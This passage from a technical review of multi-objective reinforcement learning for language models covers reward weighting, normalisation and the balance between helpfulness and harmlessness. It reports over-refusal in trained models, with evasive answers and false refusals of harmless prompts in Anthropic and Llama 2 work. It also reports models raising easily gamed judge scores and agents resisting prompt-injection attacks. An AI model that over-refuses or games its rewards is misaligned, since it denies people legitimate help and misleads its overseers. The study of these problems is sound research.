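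Using $n$ rewards requires $n+1$ passes for every token, both in training and in use. The passes can run in parallel, and with three rewards the time per response rose only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds on eight high-end processors. A server already at full capacity would probably slow down more, because three rewards require about four times as much arithmetic per token.

### Training specialists and merging them

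*SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) requires extra resources only during training. It first trains a separate specialist, or teacher, for each reward, using GDPO with very unequal weights. It then trains a single student to imitate all the teachers.

The unequal weights help when one reward rarely varies. In the paper's illustration, the first reward varies in all eight groups of a batch and the second in only one. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the second contributes 1/9, or 11%, of the variance in GDPO's advantages at equal weights. Weighting the second reward at 0.9 and the first at 0.1 raises the second's share to about 91%.

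The student writes its own answers, and at each step the teachers supply their probabilities for the next token. SMOPD trains the student to match the average of these probabilities. It also adds an ordinary GDPO update with equal weights. Without that update, the student has nothing more to learn once it matches the average.

For tool calling, the team trained one teacher for accuracy and one for format. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

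| Model | Accuracy reward (maximum 3) | Correct format | API-Bank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 1.761 | 8.8% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy teacher | 1.779 | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| Format teacher | 1.771 | 97.5% | 80.2% |
| Merged student | 1.765 | 97.5% | 87.1% |

The jump in format came entirely from the weights, since the format teacher achieved it without losing accuracy. Merging helped only on API-Bank. The GDPO result is also unusually poor, since other teams that trained the same model with GDPO on the same kind of data reported correct format in more than 80% of outputs. With the 3-billion-parameter model, every method except the teachers reached 97.5%, and joint normalisation had a slightly higher combined reward than SMOPD.

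Helpfulness and harmlessness are a harder case because the two rewards often conflict. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the two teachers averaged 5.50 and 5.52, and the merged student averaged 5.65, compared with 5.50 for GDPO. But SMOPD needs a full training run for each teacher and another for the student. With two rewards, this came to 198 steps (3 × 66), while GDPO trained for only 66. In the GD²PO paper, GDPO reached 5.60 on the same model after 100 steps, so much of SMOPD's lead may come from longer training. Running GDPO for about 200 steps would test this.

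Averaging the teachers can also produce behaviour unlike either teacher's. If the helpful teacher begins an answer with 80% probability and the harmless teacher refuses with 80% probability, a student trained only to imitate their average would do each half the time. The GDPO update can move the student away from this even split, but it sums the two rewards again.

### When each objective has its own prompts

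Objectives can also be separate from the start, as when a model trains on a mix of programming and mathematics problems. Each rollout then receives a score for only one objective, so the scores can't cancel. But the tasks still share the model's parameters, and one can dominate the updates.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured how unequal the updates are. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on four tasks, with equal numbers of prompts from each. The squared length of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics, yet the training reward for programming improved least. In a second mixture, the squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics (a gradient about 5.7 times as long), even after the model had almost stopped improving at arithmetic.

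Normalising rewards can't correct this imbalance, because GRPO already standardises them within each group. The same advantage can produce a much larger gradient on one task than on another. Wu and colleagues could not explain the difference by rewards, advantages or answer length.

They also tested whether gradient length indicates how much a model can learn from a task, by drawing more prompts from tasks with longer gradients. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 percentage points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. This is a further reason to doubt weighting rules that favour objectives with long gradients.

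### Giving more weight to the weakest task

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, choose the weights by performance instead. Their method raises the share of prompts from tasks with low rewards or slow improvement. For each task $k$, it computes

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $J_k$ is the task's average reward, minus the KL penalty, and $I_k$ is the change in its GRPO objective since the last step. Tasks with a score below the weighted average gain weight. The developer sets $\lambda$, and a larger value puts more emphasis on the lowest reward. The GRPO objective can't replace the reward here, because it can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong.

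Without the improvement term, almost all the weight went to whichever task was worst, and the model neglected the others. Even suitable weights aren't enough if one task has many prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward. The method therefore discards those prompts and samples more from the same task until each task has its intended share of useful prompts, or it reaches a resampling limit.

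Ramesh and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that also replaces uninformative prompts but does not account for how this changes the mixture of tasks. With a large $\lambda$, accuracy on the worst of nine puzzle tasks was 16 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, but the large $\lambda$ reduced average accuracy. A smaller $\lambda$ produced larger relative gains on hard tasks but somewhat worse performance on easy ones. On a mixture of mathematics, science questions and pattern puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 12.6 points higher on its worst task than one trained with DAPO. It reached DAPO's final score on that task in 5.5 hours instead of 13.3.

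Unlike RVPO, this method identifies weakness from a task's average reward, so a task that the model usually fails does gain weight. But as with the saturation-based weights, the weight of a task that the model can't learn keeps rising, because its reward stays low and doesn't improve. The method also assumes that equal rewards on different tasks indicate equally good performance. A 40% success rate may be excellent on a very hard set of puzzles and poor on an easy one, but the method would give both sets the same priority if they were improving equally fast.

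## What the imbalance means for several human preferences

A program can reliably count tokens or check a format, but helpfulness, honesty and safety require judgement, usually from a reward model trained on people's choices or a language model acting as judge. The arithmetic of joint and separate normalisation doesn't change, but these scores can be wrong, so a model may raise a score that is easy to improve without doing what people wanted.

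Helpfulness and harmlessness are the best-studied pair of preferences. Refusing to answer is almost always harmless and takes little skill, so harmlessness is often the easier objective.

### Refusal before GRPO

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this imbalance in models trained at Anthropic. Many of the early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A model could score well on a harmful request just by recognising it and declining.

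One preference model scored all the answers, so normalisation didn't cause this imbalance. Each prompt came from either a helpfulness or a harmlessness dataset, and the team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The data also contributed, because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two replies, which showed the model what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, adds that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, and changing the weights can't correct a reward that favours evasion.

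Meta let safety override helpfulness in *Llama 2* (2023). The reward was the safety score alone if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score alone. Helpfulness therefore couldn't make up for an answer being unsafe, provided the safety model gave the answer a low safety score. On Meta's test set, the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers, and 11% of the answers it flagged were safe.

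Meta also trained six versions of the model with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside about 900,000 helpfulness examples. More safety data made the model safer and false refusals more common, but the average helpfulness score did not change. False refusals stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

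Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the weight on harmlessness with a limit:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

Here $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is a cost that is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[C]+d)$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model meets it.

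Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges found the model more helpful. The team compared the constraint with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one objective, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the constraint.

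A limit lets the developer specify how far performance on an objective may slip. SA-MRPO, the saturation-based method described earlier, also raises an objective's weight when performance slips, but it doesn't set such a limit. The limit in *Safe RLHF* applies to the average cost, so low-cost answers can offset a high-cost one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

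### Over-refusal in newer models

More recent work reports the same trade-off. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a reward for safety alone may teach a model to refuse everything, and describes a hybrid reward that also favours helpfulness and a low refusal rate. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into safety training for the same reason. In their experiments, the safety of the model's answers levelled off early in training.

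Including both kinds of prompt doesn't guarantee a balance. The safety training in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used harmful and harmless tasks with a judge that scored both. Reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage partly reversed both changes, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

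*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model that can ask clarifying questions about text and images. Its reward adds points for safety, helpfulness and asking few questions, and subtracts points for refusing harmless requests. When safety and over-refusal had nearly equal weights, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the final design gives safety a much larger weight. In early experiments, the reward for asking few questions also discouraged the model from seeking clarification when a request was risky. An easy side objective can thus harm safety, much as brevity can harm correctness.

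OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) makes refusal less rewarding. An answer gets a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful, and an unsafe answer gets none. A bare refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness, while an answer that offers a safe alternative to a harmful request can score well. Like the conditional rewards described earlier, this makes it harder for the model to collect easy reward, in this case by refusing, but it depends on accurate scoring of safety and helpfulness.

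### When a learned model gives the score

In the GD²PO paper, Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared joint normalisation with GDPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, using a learned reward model for each. The table averages their scores over three test sets:

| Model | Normalisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Joint | 5.17 | 6.34 | 5.76 |
| | Separate | 5.22 | 6.30 | 5.76 |
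| Qwen2.5-7B | Joint | 4.87 | 5.98 | 5.43 |
| | Separate | 5.06 | 6.14 | 5.60 |

Separate normalisation improved both scores on the Qwen model, but on the Llama model it raised helpfulness and slightly lowered harmlessness. The same reward models scored the answers in training and testing, so even the Qwen gains may partly reflect a better fit to those reward models. The two objectives also conflicted throughout training, whereas in tool calling the conflict often faded.

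A binary reward has no effect on the update when every answer in a group earns it. A learned reward model almost never gives 16 answers exactly the same score, so its reward still has an effect when the objective is saturated. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe and all 16 answers are harmless. Normalising each reward separately enlarges the tiny differences in their harmlessness scores, as it does with any nearly constant reward, so harmlessness influences the update as much as helpfulness. If the harmlessness model gives slightly higher scores to answers with warnings, the trained model may learn to add warnings to recipes.

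The scores are also much less accurate than a token count. In the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model correctly classified 85% to 96% of answers as safe or unsafe, but identified the more harmful of two answers only 74% to 76% of the time. Human labellers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, so there was often no clear preference for a model to learn.

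There is less evidence on honesty. Bai and colleagues treated it as part of helpfulness by telling crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful. Training improved the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, but the researchers didn't expect this kind of training to be the best approach to honesty. A judge who can't check a claim may reward a confident error, and normalising the score can't correct that mistake.

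### Agents that must finish a task and resist an attack

Agents face a similar conflict between completing tasks and resisting attacks, since an agent that avoids tools can't fall for malicious instructions hidden in their output. In the agent experiment mentioned earlier, Hu and colleagues trained agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment, and rewarded task success and resistance to such attacks equally. CorrGRPO balanced the two goals better than GRPO with two of the three models.

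CorrGRPO did better than GRPO with all three models on two benchmarks the agents hadn't trained on. The table gives percentages before training, after GRPO and after CorrGRPO. The combined measure averages task success with and without an attack, and counts a case as zero if the attack succeeds.

| Model | Agent Security Bench: tasks completed without an attack | Agent Security Bench: combined measure | InjecAgent: successful attacks |
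|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.00 / 21.75 / 26.00 | 6.13 / 14.88 / 18.13 | 27.12 / 8.80 / 5.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.75 / 30.00 / 59.75 | 42.00 / 31.38 / 47.88 | 36.17 / 13.53 / 6.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.00 / 60.00 / 70.00 | 49.63 / 57.38 / 58.63 | 34.86 / 13.94 / 7.98 |

GRPO more than halved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's success on ordinary tasks in Agent Security Bench, while CorrGRPO preserved most of it. This loss did not appear in AgentDojo, where the GRPO model completed 19 of 21 tasks when no attack was present, one more than the CorrGRPO model.

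Excessive caution can't fully explain the loss, since the GRPO model completed more tasks under attack (41.75%) than without one (30.00%). It had trained only on attacked cases and may have learned behaviour that suits them. CorrGRPO trained on the same cases but did better, possibly because it doesn't amplify rare failures. If an attack succeeds against one rollout in a group of 16 and the task scores are all equal, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −3.87, while CorrGRPO gives it −0.94. As successful attacks become rare, GRPO may give too much weight to the few that remain. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it has no GDPO run for comparison. Hu and colleagues caution that their normalisation doesn't correct biased or misspecified rewards.

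### Rubrics with many criteria

Developers increasingly grade open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores one by one, as in the medical experiments with RVPO. Some criteria, such as fluency, are easy to satisfy, while others test for what the user mainly asked for. In an example from *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a first-person role play. With fixed weights on the criteria, a detailed, fluent answer ranked highly even though it wasn't in the first person.

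Their method recalculates the weights for each group of answers:

1. A judge compares the answers in pairs and scores each on every criterion from 0 to 10.
2. The method combines the scores using the declared weights, and each answer's wins and losses give it a provisional reward.
3. For each criterion, the method averages the scores, counting answers with a higher provisional reward more heavily, and divides by 10. The result, $P_k$, estimates how well the better answers already satisfy criterion $k$.
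4. It multiplies each declared weight $w_k$ by the remaining room for improvement and rescales the weights so that their total stays the same:

$$\tilde w_k \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

5. It recalculates the wins and losses with the new weights and uses them as the final reward.

Huang and colleagues set $\gamma = 2$. If two criteria have equal declared weights and $P$ is 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other, the factors are about 0.01 and 0.36, so the harder criterion gets 97% of the weight. SA-MRPO uses almost the same rule but measures saturation over the whole batch rather than for each prompt.

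The team trained three models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and tested them on six benchmarks. Focal Reward beat every fixed-rule method on all 18 combinations of model and benchmark when the declared weights came from GPT-4o, and on 17 when the declared weights were equal. The better of these two versions beat the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. Two methods that guard against weak spots, a veto for breaking hard rules and a weighting based on the lowest score, did worse than fixed weights on all three models.

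Focal Reward's gains were mostly on hard criteria, as intended. On general prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model passed 47.4% of the criteria it had initially failed, compared with 39.2% under fixed weights. Across all three models and both subject areas, the gain on these hard criteria was 5 to 10 points, while the pass rate on easy criteria changed by less than one point.

One comparison also suggests that the weights had to change during training. Computing Focal Reward's weights once and freezing them lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same score as equal fixed weights gave.

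Huang and colleagues count it as a strength that the declared weights made little difference. Equal weights and GPT-4o's weights were clearly different at first, but their distributions after adjustment had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions. This figure compares averages over five levels of room for improvement, so the weights on individual criteria may differ more. Such robustness is useful if the declared weights were a guess, but a drawback if they express priorities. Suppose a developer weights safety three times as heavily as style, and $P$ is 0.9 for safety and 0.6 for style. The adjusted weights are in the ratio 0.03 to 0.16, so style gets 84% of the total.

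### Different people want different things

All these methods balance different qualities of an answer. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which each score measures one person's satisfaction with a shared plan, such as a group trip where one traveller wants museums and another wants the beach.

A judge's single overall score hides how much weight each of these people gets. If two travellers' satisfaction is 9 and 3 out of 10, equal weights give the plan a 6.0, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give it a 6.6. Zheng and colleagues found that such weights drift. They rewrote each of 60 travel plans in 55 ways without changing the content and had three language models score them. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance of the scores across rewrites rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight.

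Asking one judge for each person's weight and satisfaction separately isolated the effect of the weights. With eight travellers, drifting weights moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation among the versions of that plan. A shift of this size can reverse the order of two plans of similar quality, and GRPO learns only from comparisons between plans. The proposed solution, DecompR, sets each person's weight from the request before the judge sees any plan, based on how much that person will probably have to give up. The judge then estimates each person's satisfaction separately.

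Fixed weights make the reward consistent, but someone still has to decide whether people who give up more should count for more. Normalising each traveller's reward separately doesn't settle this either, and it would give more influence to travellers who are harder to please. In a group of 16 plans, satisfying a traveller who likes half of them would add 2 to a plan's advantage, while satisfying one who likes only a single plan would add 4.1. Two people who always agree are still two people, unlike two rubric criteria that always agree, which may count the same quality twice.

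*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) draws the same distinction between conflicting objectives and disagreement among people with a legitimate stake in the answer. Bao, Huang and colleagues argue that developers often lose information about this disagreement before training starts, by averaging people's labels or discarding examples on which people disagree. A reward built from such data can balance helpfulness and harmlessness perfectly and still leave out a minority's view of what is harmful.

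### Equal influence is also a choice

A developer may have made the rewards unequal on purpose. Separate normalisation, which Ichihara and colleagues present as a way of treating all rewards equitably, could then undo that choice. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives an answer to a sensitive prompt 1 point for complying and 0.5 for being safe. If the two rewards are added, an unsafe answer that complies scores higher than a safe refusal.

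Suppose a model gives 16 answers to such a prompt:

| Kind of answer | Number | Total reward | Joint normalisation | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, safe | 8 | 1.5 | +0.97 | +1.14 |
| Refuses, safe | 7 | 0.5 | −1.10 | −0.88 |
| Complies, unsafe | 1 | 1.0 | −0.06 | −2.99 |

Joint normalisation keeps the declared order. Separate normalisation reverses the order of the last two kinds of answer. Many people would prefer that result, but it occurs only because unsafe answers are rare in this group. With seven unsafe answers and one refusal, the refusal would get −2.99 and each unsafe answer −0.88. Separate normalisation penalises the rarer failure more heavily, whichever it is. It would also cancel the large safety weight in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* if a developer applied that weight before normalising.

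Joint normalisation has the opposite problem. It preserves the declared points when comparing two answers, but each objective's contribution to learning depends on how much its scores vary within the group. In the table, safety accounts for only about 6% of the variance, ignoring covariance, and its share would shrink further as unsafe answers became rarer. A developer who gave safety half as many points as compliance probably didn't intend its share to be so small.

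If the developer intends the numbers to set how much of one quality makes up for a loss of another, the raw scales should be kept. If the numbers are meant to set how much the model learns from each objective, normalising each reward separately and then applying the weights is closer to that intention. Neither method suits a safety rule that no amount of helpfulness should offset. A conditional reward or a limit expresses that priority more directly.

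### What others would need to check the priorities

Outsiders can't check a developer's priorities from published reward weights alone, because the same weights can produce very different models. The developer also needs to state each reward's range, any conditions or thresholds, and whether the weights apply before or after normalisation. If the developer also reported each reward's share of the advantage's variance throughout training, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, outsiders could see how far each reward's effective weight departed from its declared weight.

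A priority is easiest to check if the developer states it before training as a result, such as at most 1% unsafe answers on one test set and at most 3% refusals on another. A safety weight of 0.5 doesn't give the developer a result to check. The tests should include harmless prompts that look dangerous, because ordinary prompts barely revealed Llama 2's false refusals. They should also include an environment unlike the one used in training, because testing in AgentDojo didn't reveal the GRPO agent's loss of usefulness.

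Bao and colleagues call for reporting results separately for each objective, because a single score can't show whether a model became safer by becoming less useful. Results from several runs with different weights would show how much helpfulness the model lost for each gain in safety. The developer should use a different judge for testing than for training, and publish how often each judge agrees with people. Where people disagree with each other, the developer should report whose labels it used, how it combined them, and how satisfied each group was with the final model.
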